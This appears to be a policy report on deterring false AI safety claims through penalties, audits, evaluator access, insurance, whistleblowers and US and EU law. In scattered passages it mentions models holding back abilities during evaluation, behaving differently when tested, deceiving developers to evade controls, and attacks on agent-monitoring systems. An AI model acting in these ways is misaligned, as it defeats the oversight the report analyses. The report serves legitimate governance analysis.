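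These penalties work only if someone eventually finds out whether the claim was true. deVadoss suggests that cloud platforms and app stores could supply records of how customers use a system. Such records could help check a claim that classifiers screen all conversations, or that a model refuses 98% of dangerous requests, because outsiders with the logs could count the exceptions. They would not help check a claim that a catastrophe is very unlikely, since there may be no relevant events to count for decades.

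### When developers sincerely disagree about the risk

The minimum of B/p applies to a developer that knows it is lying. An overconfident developer might have a hidden-risk model but believe the chance of that is only 1%. It would put its chance of a penalty at 0.01 × 0.4 + 0.99 × 0.05, or about 5.4%, and keep calling its model safe until the penalty reached about 1,870, which is close to the 2,000 at which sound developers stop making safety claims. Penalties for false claims therefore do little to restrain developers that are sincerely wrong.

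Charging developers for the harm they do has the same weakness. Economists often recommend such charges because a company that has to pay for all the harm it causes will go ahead only if the benefits exceed the harm. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, show that this works for AI if developers and regulators agree about the risks. Suppose they disagree about a release that is worth 100 and might do 2,000 of harm. The regulator thinks the chance of harm is 10%, and the developer thinks it is 1%. The regulator expects 200 of harm and wants to stop the release, but the developer expects to pay only 20 and goes ahead.

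The regulator could stop the release by charging the developer 200 in advance, based on its own estimate. But a small trial might be better, because it could reveal who is right. An optimistic developer expects the trial to go well, so it will want to include more people than the regulator thinks wise. The charge that would correct this depends on how optimistic the developer is, which the regulator cannot observe. If the regulator asked, developers would exaggerate their worries to pay less.

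Guerreiro and colleagues recommend limiting the number of users instead. When a model's risks are uncertain enough, the regulator allows only a small trial, then uses the results to decide whether to permit a full release. They cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a similar, voluntary step. Unlike charges after the event, this approach also works when developers can't pay for all the harm they might do.

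Large fines are still useful here because they can enforce the limit. A developer may be wrong about how dangerous its model is, but it knows how many users it has let in. As long as somebody is counting them, the developer cannot convince itself that the fine is unlikely to apply. The same is true of a fine for skipping a required test.

Guerreiro and colleagues use the regulator's beliefs to measure what is best for society, so their recommendation depends on the regulator's judgement. If the regulator is too fearful, it will block useful models, and a developer that was right to be confident will have no way to prove it. A small trial is also much better at revealing common harms, such as fraud or manipulation, than a rare disaster. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe with each use, a trial of 10,000 uses has about a 1% chance of revealing the danger.

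## Who can find out that a safety claim is false?

Small trials can miss rare dangers, and auditors and customers miss problems too. This limits every penalty scheme. The minimum penalty needed to deter a false claim is B/p, where B is the developer's gain from the claim and p is the chance that it is caught and punished, so the minimum rises as p falls.

A developer is penalized for a false claim only if somebody checks the claim, finds the problem and reports it. If inspectors check half of all safety claims, find 80% of the hidden risks in the models they check, and report everything they find, the chance p that a false claim is caught and reported is 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.4, and a penalty of 250 stops the lying. If poor access cuts the share they find to 20%, and they report only half of what they find because they depend on the developer's goodwill, p falls to 0.05. The penalty then has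 to reach 2,000, but sound developers also stop making claims at that level, so no workable penalty is left.

People can also discover that a safety claim is false without any inspection, if the model causes harm often enough for them to notice. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model carries a hidden risk, and that a model with this risk has a 30% chance of causing a visible incident in any week. After eight weeks without an incident, the chance that the model carries the risk falls to about 2%. If the weekly chance of an incident is only 1%, it falls to just 28%. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) counted weeks of deployment without major incidents as evidence about Claude Opus 4.6. Those weeks are good evidence about everyday misbehaviour but weak evidence about harm that would occur only in rare circumstances.

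### Which claims to audit, and how often

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies an agency that pays people according to what they report about themselves and can check only some of the reports. One example is a US benefit for people with few assets, where officials can't verify what every applicant owns.

For AI, suppose a developer can apply for a full release worth 100 or a limited release worth 40, or admit a serious problem and get nothing. A false claim carries a penalty of 250, including whatever the developer loses when the regulator withdraws its approval, and audits always find the truth. Nobody gains by falsely admitting a problem, so the regulator should not spend audits on admissions. For the other claims, the formula is

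audit rate = (value of the claim − u) / penalty,

where u is the most a liar can expect to earn. To stop all lying, u has to be zero, so the regulator must audit at least 40% of the claims for full release and 16% of those for limited release. If it audited only the claims for full release, hidden-risk developers would apply for limited releases instead.

An audit rate slightly below the required one can be almost useless. In a numerical example from Das and colleagues, every applicant who can gain by lying lies if the agency audits fewer than a quarter of the favourable reports, and none lies if it audits more. The agency's average gain per applicant jumps from 0.25 to almost 1.9 at that threshold, and further audits waste money. A regulator that doesn't know exactly what a release is worth should therefore audit well above the rate it calculates.

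Another difficulty is that, with a fixed audit budget, each liar is less likely to be audited when others lie too. Suppose the regulator approves every model whose developer calls it safe, and can afford 30 audits for every 100 developers. If only the 70 developers with safe models make the claim, each has a 43% chance of being audited. At that rate, a liar would expect to lose 107, which is more than it would gain. If all 100 make the claim, the chance falls to 30% and a liar expects to lose only 75, which is less than it gains.

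Das and colleagues assume that developers will settle on whichever outcome is worst for the regulator. To rule out mass lying, the regulator needs the capacity for just over 40 audits. It can then announce that it will carry out all of them if suspiciously many developers claim to be safe. If this works, only 70 developers will claim to be safe and about 28 audits will be enough. Some inspectors will then seem unnecessary, but cutting their jobs would bring back the risk of mass lying.

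The regulator also has to know roughly how many developers are sound. If it doesn't, it can use the paper's method of trying different audit policies and gradually favouring those that work best. The method's average shortfall against the best fixed policy shrinks as the number of rounds grows. A benefits office could run hundreds of rounds, but an AI regulator would see only a few major releases a year and would learn slowly. The model also leaves out honest errors, so within it a higher penalty can only help.

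### Auditing when everyone seems honest

All of this assumes that the regulator can commit to an audit rate. Suppose an audit costs the regulator 0.4, on the scale where it gains 1 by approving a sound model and loses 4 by approving one with a hidden risk. An audit that finds a hidden risk lets the regulator withdraw the model before it does harm. If the regulator audits 40% of claims and every developer is honest, it pays for 28 audits and finds nothing. A finance ministry would be tempted to cancel the audits, and developers that noticed would start lying again.

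Without a commitment, an audit is worth its cost only if at least 10% of claims are false, since 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. The share of false claims therefore settles at 10%, so about 8 of the 30 hidden-risk developers lie.

| Per 100 developers | Liars | Audits | Receiver's gain after paying for audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver commits to auditing 40% of claims | 0 | 28 | 59 |
| Receiver audits only when it seems worthwhile | 8 | 31 | 39 |

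A receiver of safety claims that does not commit to an audit policy in advance carries out more audits than one that does, and still gets worse results. A legislature could help by setting the audit rate in law and having the claims to audit chosen by public lottery. It should not judge inspectors by how many false claims they find, because inspectors who deter lying completely will find none.

### When the audited company pays the auditor

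In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, certain polluting plants must have a private auditor measure their emissions. The plants traditionally chose and paid their own auditors. In a two-year experiment, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan put 233 of 473 plants, chosen at random, under a new system and left the rest under the old one (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

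Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were.

Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in the air, but 59% did. Many of their reported readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut it most. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from their incentives rather than from hiring better people.

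The experiment introduced random assignment, central payment and rechecking together, so it does not show how much each contributed to the improvement. But it suggests that a second opinion can be nearly worthless when the audited company buys it. Suppose three firms audit AI models and find 80%, 50% and 20% of hidden risks respectively. If developers choose their auditors, one with hidden risks will hire the third firm, so the penalty has to be at least 500 even if every developer is audited. If the regulator assigns auditors at random, the average share found is 50% and a penalty of 200 is enough.

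Pollution is easier to recheck than most safety claims, because a second technician can sample the same chimney. Two competent, honest auditors could disagree about whether the risk from an AI model is "low", and a regulator that docked one auditor's pay for disagreeing might only teach auditors to copy each other.

### When customers can check for themselves

Claims can also become more honest when customers can check them more easily. *Wintertime for Deceptive Advertising?* (Zinman and Zitzewitz, 2016) compared the snowfall that ski resorts reported with government weather data. The resorts reported 23% more fresh snow at weekends, when exaggeration could attract more skiers, but the weather data showed no comparable difference. Resorts with more to gain from exaggerating did it more.

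Near the end of the study period, a phone app began letting skiers post reports from the slopes. Resorts then exaggerated their snow reports much less, especially where iPhone reception was better. The data leave little time to see whether the improvement lasted, but the link with reception makes other explanations less likely. Resorts that exaggerated had become more likely to annoy customers who could tell others straight away, while the fine for a false report had not gone up.

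Users of AI models already post examples of errors, strange behaviour and failed safeguards. This should discourage developers from understating how often their chatbots make things up. It works less well for claims about whether a model will help someone make a biological weapon, since most users never ask for such help, and anyone who gets it is unlikely to report it.

### What evaluators of AI models can see

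Evaluators of AI models often have less access than auditors who measure pollution. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that companies typically give evaluators days rather than weeks to test a model. For example, the UK AI Security Institute and the evaluation company Apollo Research had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper proposes three levels of access.

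| Access level | What evaluators can do with the model | Information about the model | Where it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Ask questions and read the answers | Minimal | A minor update or a model with low risk |
| AL2 | Also see some internal data, such as the probabilities behind each word | Substantial | A large jump in abilities |
| AL3 | Examine all of its internal workings and retrain it | Comprehensive | A step change in abilities, or a release that depends on the results |

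Greater access mainly reduces the number of dangers that evaluators miss. An evaluator who can only ask a model questions may not be able to tell whether it lacks a dangerous ability or is holding it back. Being able to retrain the model gives the evaluator a better chance of drawing the ability out. More time and information can also prevent false alarms, because evaluators can repeat a test that gives a surprising result and look for mistakes in it. In the running example, better access therefore raises p and lowers q, and each change widens the range of workable penalties.

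Developers worry that evaluators will leak their secrets. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that even word probabilities can reveal details such as a model's size, and that evaluators who work for several companies might carry knowledge from one to another. They think the risks are manageable with measures common in other industries, such as temporary accounts and rooms where auditors can read documents but not remove them. In August 2026, METR, an evaluator, disclosed that somebody had stolen one of its access keys for public models and that attackers had later probed its systems, although it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

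Access is only part of what makes an audit convincing. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which rate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. The first matches the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for all leading developers. It recommends the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At that level, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's word and examine the company as a whole, including its security, its decision-making and the models it uses only internally.

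The two highest levels are not yet feasible, and only at the fourth level could auditors rule out serious deception by the company. This is a problem for penalty schemes, which mainly aim to deter deliberate lies. Today's audits are probably better at catching honest errors, such as forgetting to switch on a safeguard, than false evidence prepared by the company. Models may also behave differently during a test than in ordinary use.

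### Is the tested model the one people use?

An evaluation is weak evidence about the model that customers use if the developer has changed it since the test. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines nine companies that offer models over the internet. A company can alter such a service at any time by retraining the model, rewriting its standing instructions or adjusting the filters around it. Abraham and Bucknall call a change silent if it affects users and the company does not disclose what changed, in which version and when.

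| What outsiders can find or do | Companies, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Version labels for the models on offer | 9 |
| Safety results with numbers | 7 |
| The exact version that the company evaluated, under a name customers can request | 1 |
| Confirm that the model answering them is the one in the safety report | 0 |
| Run benchmarks without a possible breach of the terms of service | 3 |

OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" but does not say which dated version OpenAI tested. Customers' software can request a version dated 7 August 2025, and readers cannot tell from the report whether the results apply to it. Anthropic is the only company that named an exact version, but some of its results for dangerous abilities were the highest scores across several internal versions. Reporting the highest score is cautious, but it means that some results do not describe the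 model on sale.

A label can also stay the same while the model behind it changes. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten documented releases in nineteen months. Customers could follow these changes in the release notes, but if a company published no notes, no one outside it could be sure that the model had changed.

Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, already identifies each version by a hash, a code calculated from the model's files that changes if the files do. An evaluator can record the hash and check later that the service still offers the same version. That check would not have exposed the gap in Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers, because the model was the same and only the filter was missing. Abraham and Bucknall therefore propose that companies also log changes to filters, instructions and other components, and repeat their evaluations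 when a model's abilities or refusals change by more than a set amount.

Contracts are another obstacle. Cohere, which scored second-highest for openness, forbids customers to use its service for benchmarking. Five other companies ban certain competitive uses in terms broad enough to discourage benchmarking. Abraham and Bucknall recommend legal protection for benchmarking in good faith. One person scored the companies and another then checked the evidence. They used only public documents and ordinary access, so the study shows what outsiders can verify. The companies may keep much better records internally.

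### What METR could see and say about Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic shows how quickly terms of access can change. In October 2026 METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which reviews what Anthropic's August risk report concluded about misalignment. The reviewers had only the internal version of the report to work from and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have blocked the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

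METR's reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause one, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even with limited access, METR could correct an impression that readers of the public version could not.

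| METR's work | What METR could see | What Anthropic could do to the findings |
|---|---|---|
| October review of misalignment | The internal risk report | Block or redact them |
| November review of automated research | The private report and extensive other internal data | Redact non-public information, but METR could say so and say whether its findings depended on it |
| Team inside Anthropic, announced in October | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can see | Make narrow redactions, which METR could dispute in public |

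The right to block a review matters even if the company never uses it. Readers see only the reviews that the company allowed, so a favourable one is slightly weaker evidence. A reviewer who wants to be invited back may also soften a criticism without being asked.

Under the newest arrangement, described in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal systems, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company wants outsiders to study information it cannot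 publish and share their conclusions instead.

On October 5, ten days before the announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people familiar with the talks about the terms who were cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Both companies still choose their own evaluators.

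Outsiders can reach firmer conclusions about a safeguard than about overall risk, because they can try to defeat the safeguard. In March 2026 a METR employee finished three weeks of attacks on some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, later did the same at OpenAI. Preparing for an outside check can also uncover problems. Anthropic came across the transcripts containing its fourth cybersecurity incident while gathering material for METR.

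A check at one company cannot show whether its rivals are safer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* partly addressed this with a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Such statements take little effort to provide and help readers judge how much to trust the unredacted text.

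### Who should do the checking?

Developers that choose their own evaluators can start quickly and pick experts they trust with their secrets. Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture in September 2026, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. But Gujarat's plants got their flattering pollution reports in the same way, by choosing their own evaluators. Anthropic seems to accept this objection, since it said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

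Licensing evaluators would not solve this if developers still chose among them. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes this criticism of American proposals for competing private verifiers, which developers would typically select and pay. A verifier known for strictness would lose customers. Miles Brundage, whose institute promotes AI audits, told Fortune (2026) that large businesses buying AI might demand audits themselves. Those buyers would want auditors to be strict, but mainly about flaws that could hurt the buyers.

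A nonprofit such as METR can operate without audit fees, but it still depends on developers for access. A developer can punish a critical evaluator by not inviting it back, and losing access may matter as much to a research organisation as losing fees does to a consulting firm.

#### Auditors assigned by government

A government could copy Gujarat more directly by collecting a fee from every developer, paying auditors from a common fund and assigning them at random. *Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US body that oversees company auditors. This overseer could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It could also repeat a sample of audits, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

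The main objection to assigning auditors at random is that few people can do the work. Random assignment would achieve little if only three organisations understand the models, and the best of them may not want to work for a government. Developers also fear leaks. Reuters reports discussions about barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once, which would make frequent rotation difficult. The government also might not want to find problems, for instance if it believes it is in a race with China. The best compromise is probably for the government to assign auditors from an approved list, keep them at one company for a fixed term and require a break before they move to a rival.

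#### Insurers with money at stake

An insurer has a reason to find hidden risks because it pays for the accidents, unlike an auditor, which a developer may hire for its lenience. Suppose a policy pays out 2,000 after an accident. If the chance of an accident is 10% for a model with hidden risks and 1% for a sound one, the expected payouts are 200 and 20. If 30% of developers have models with hidden risks, an insurer that cannot tell the models apart must charge every developer at least 74 to break even. A rival that spends 10 on testing each applicant and insures only the sound models can charge about 34, so it wins all the developers with sound models.

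Insurers have less reason to test models for the risk of rare catastrophes. Suppose the chance of an accident is one in 10,000 for a model with a hidden risk and one in 100,000 for a sound one. If the policy pays at most 10,000, the expected payouts are 1 and 0.1, and no insurer would spend 10 on a test to tell the two models apart. If the policy paid up to 1,000,000, the expected payouts would be 100 and 10 and the test would be worthwhile, but the insurer would need enough capital to pay a claim that large.

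*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout, 2025) proposes compulsory insurance from a single specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by its customers. It would cover a few leading developers for catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Insurers in other markets have won business by charging too little for risk, and a single insurer would have no competitors that could do this. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but the company did not fund the research.

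Insurers also need to know what they are insuring, but CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says that they cannot tell which models their customers use or whether the safety measures those customers describe exist. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify this kind of information. Insurers would therefore have to hire the same scarce evaluators as everyone else, although they would have a stronger reason to want to know about problems. An insurer can refuse to cover a developer that does not allow an inspection, but this puts pressure on the developer only if it needs the insurance.

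#### Whistleblowers

Employees may know that a claim is false without any special access. Suppose 20 people know about a hidden risk and each has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, which is higher than many audits could achieve. A developer can reduce this to about 10% by telling only five people, but those who don't know about the risk can't help to fix it.

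An employee who speaks out may lose a career and valuable shares. In 2026 David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and said publicly that the leading companies were not being nearly careful enough. Mowshowitz reports in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that OpenAI fired three safety researchers the same week. Whatever the reasons, the firings may have discouraged their colleagues from speaking up. Rewards and legal protection could raise each person's chance of speaking out above the 2% in the example. Even at 5%, the chance of exposure with 20 people would be about 64%.

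Rewards may also attract mistaken or malicious reports. An employee may see only part of the evidence, or may sincerely disagree with a reasonable judgment. Employees also can't report a danger that no one in the company has noticed. But a tip can be useful without proof if it tells an auditor where to look. An auditor who already has access to the company's records could check it in days, while a journalist with the same tip might have to choose between the employee's word and the company's denial.

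## What do current laws require and punish?

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires leading AI developers to publish safety information and bans some false safety claims. Since January 2026, it has also protected employees who assess or manage catastrophic risks at these developers when they report a danger. If an employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the developer has to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and the European Union has its own rules.

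### California's SB 53

SB 53 covers "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It does not cover a developer that builds an equally dangerous model with less computing power, though a state department must recommend updates to the definition every year.

Most duties fall on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. With each new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators were involved. About every three months, it must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from models it uses internally.

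"Catastrophic risk" here means only a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A false claim about how often a chatbot gives bad medical advice would therefore have to be addressed under other laws.

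The duty to follow the framework turns some voluntary promises into enforceable ones. When critics accused OpenAI of breaking its framework with GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. A California court could now settle a dispute like that, but only if the state's Attorney General sued. The developer also writes its own framework and can change it if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. SB 53 doesn't require the justification to list every promise the developer has weakened, so the silent revisions that Zhu counted could continue.

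SB 53 doesn't require developers to run any specific test. They have to run only the tests they promise in their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise little.

#### What counts as a false statement

SB 53 bans any "materially false or misleading statement" by a developer about the catastrophic risks of its models or what it does to control them. Large developers also must not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. "Misleading" can cover a true statement that leaves out something important.

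The ban exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a developer believes and announces that its bioweapon filters screen every conversation, but has never checked whether they run on its contractors' traffic. A court could still decide that the claim was unreasonable, even though the developer made it in good faith. SB 53 therefore covers more than deliberate lies, which gives developers some reason to check a claim before making it.

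The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller developer that makes the same false claim faces no fine under the law.

Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and added the exemption for good faith, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, according to a later analysis for the California Legislature. The final law omits an earlier version's requirement for annual outside audits from 2030.

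Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. Most qualifying incidents involve actual deaths, injuries or a catastrophe. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk. The break-ins by Claude models that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 would probably not qualify, since Anthropic blamed a misconfigured test and reported no injuries.

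### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally went further than California's SB 53. The 2025 bill banned large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes and signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, drops that ban and closely follows SB 53, including its wording on false statements. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

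The amendment also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their earlier level, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. In other respects, New York is stricter than California. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and a new office, which large developers will pay for, can add reporting requirements without a new law. The office could use this power to require developers to report their results in a form that outsiders can compare.

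Illinois followed in July 2026. Its law is the first state law to require independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on what the auditor finds.

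The auditor must check whether the developer follows its framework and whether it obeys the ban on false statements. The second check could be the most useful part of the law, because the auditor can compare the public version of a risk report with the unredacted one. A developer that left an important doubt out of the public version would have to explain the omission to an auditor who had read both.

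But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, just as polluting plants in Gujarat chose and paid the auditors who gave them flattering reports. The auditor checks compliance with the developer's own framework and does not have to test whether a model is dangerous. The Act entitles state officials only to a redacted copy of the audit report.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets stricter duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 requires their developers to evaluate them, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. Developers must also reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Most of the evaluation results go to the European Commission instead of the public.

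The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to the Commission's *Article 101*, the developer must have broken the rules intentionally or negligently, for example by supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information when the Commission asks for it. The fuller text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* also covers refusing to give the Commission access to a model. The rules on misleading information apply to what developers tell the Commission, and don't directly cover a misleading blog post or interview.

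| | California | New York, from 2027 | Illinois, from 2027 (framework and audits from 2028) | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What developers must publish | Framework, and a risk summary with each new model | Same | Same, plus a redacted audit report | Summary of training data |
| What they must report to officials | Risks from internal use; incidents within 15 days | Same, but incidents within 72 hours | Same as New York | Technical documents on request; serious incidents |
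| False statements covered | Materially false or misleading ones about catastrophic risk or the framework | Same | Same | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the Commission |
| Is good faith a defence? | Yes, if the statement was also reasonable | Same | Same | Not by itself, but fines require intent or negligence |
| Is testing compulsory? | Only what the framework promises | Same | Same | Yes, for models with systemic risk |
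| Who may inspect | The law creates no inspector | The law creates no inspector | An auditor that the developer hires | The Commission |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) is the source for the Illinois penalties and also reports that only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law.

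### Congress

Congress may replace the state laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would bar states for three years from regulating how developers build AI models. In exchange, large developers would have to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

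The two representatives later split the draft into 11 bills. The rules for the most powerful models went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925; Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). It would require safety plans, incident reports and reviews by independent organisations. In September it was still in committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a full House vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

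The Democrats then won majorities in both chambers in the midterm elections. On 1 December, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it was still unclear what Congress would do about AI. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### Are the fines large enough?

A penalty deters a lie only if it is at least the gain from the lie divided by the chance of punishment. Suppose a false safety claim lets a developer release a model earlier and earn an extra $100 million. California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, so the developer would keep $99 million even if the state always caught the lie and imposed the maximum. With a 40% chance of punishment, the fine would have to be at least $250 million to deter the lie, or 250 times California's maximum.

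The next table shows how likely punishment must be to deter a lie if the authorities always impose the maximum fine. The gains and turnovers are illustrative.

| Fine | Amount | Chance needed for a gain of $100 million | Chance needed for a gain of $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One violation in California | $1 million | Even 100% is too low | Even 100% is too low |
| A first violation in all three states at once | $3 million | Even 100% is too low | Even 100% is too low |
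| 34 violations in New York | $100 million | 100% | Even 100% is too low |
| One violation lasting a year under the June draft in Congress | $365 million | 27% | Even 100% is too low |
| EU fine on a turnover of $10 billion | $300 million | 33% | Even 100% is too low |
| EU fine on a turnover of $50 billion | $1.5 billion | 7% | 67% |

Of the fines described here, only the EU's could deter a developer from telling a lie worth $1 billion, and only if the developer is large and expects about a two-in-three chance of being caught. The fine is based on the previous year's turnover, so it is weakest against developers whose sales are growing quickly.

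The state fines are also too small to make a reluctant developer publish a risk assessment. If an honest assessment would delay a release worth $100 million, a developer that cares only about money will pay a $1 million fine rather than publish one.

#### What the arithmetic leaves out

A developer might commit several violations at once, for example by repeating a false claim in a system card, a risk report and an interview, and also breaking its framework. SB 53 doesn't specify whether repeating a claim counts as a new violation. If a developer gains $100 million and has a 40% chance of being punished, the penalty must be $250 million to offset the gain on average. Under New York's rates, that would take 84 violations, so a court would have to count violations very broadly.

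The AI Act also lets the Commission take away a developer's gain by restricting or withdrawing a model. Suppose a developer expects to earn $1 billion from a release and faces an EU fine of $1.5 billion for lying about the model's safety. With the fine alone, the chance of punishment must be at least two-thirds to deter the lie. If the Commission also withdraws the model halfway through its commercial life, the developer loses another $500 million, and the required chance falls to a half.

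Customers may punish a developer more than the state does. In Rao and Wang's study, demand for all four products fell after the FTC acted. A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion would lose $1 billion if its sales fell by 2% for a year. But customers have less reason to leave when the danger is to strangers.

The fines could also be smaller than the table assumes. The state laws tie the amount to the severity of the violation, so a court may impose much less than the maximum. The good-faith exemption makes it harder to punish liars, because prosecutors may need internal messages to show that a developer doubted its own claim. If this cut the chance of punishment from 40% to 20%, the penalty needed to deter a false claim that gains a developer $100 million would double to $500 million.

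### General laws against deception

The AI laws add to older laws against deception, which can carry larger penalties and cover claims about everyday harm.

#### The Federal Trade Commission

Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions, and the FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead them. Under the agency's substantiation policy, a company needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. If it advertises that tests support the claim, it must have those tests.

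The amount of evidence the FTC expects for a claim depends partly on the harm the claim could do if false and the cost of checking it. This flexibility suits AI, since a claim that a model won't help anyone make a weapon should need more support than a claim that it answers quickly. But section 5 works best for claims that influence customers. Few customers read technical conclusions about catastrophic risk, so a developer could argue that a false one did not affect what anyone bought.

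The FTC also usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It has to obtain an order against the company and then show that the company broke it, unless the claim violated a specific rule or the company knew the FTC had already found the same practice deceptive. A developer may therefore risk little money the first time it deceives customers, but a great deal if it does so again.

On 30 September 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The investigation concerns alleged unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers (ABC News, *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately comment (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, 2026). The agency had not said whether it had found any violations (Keith, *FTC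 Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, 2026).

In October, the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with some of their marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Investigators could use these to compare what the companies told customers with what their staff knew at the time.

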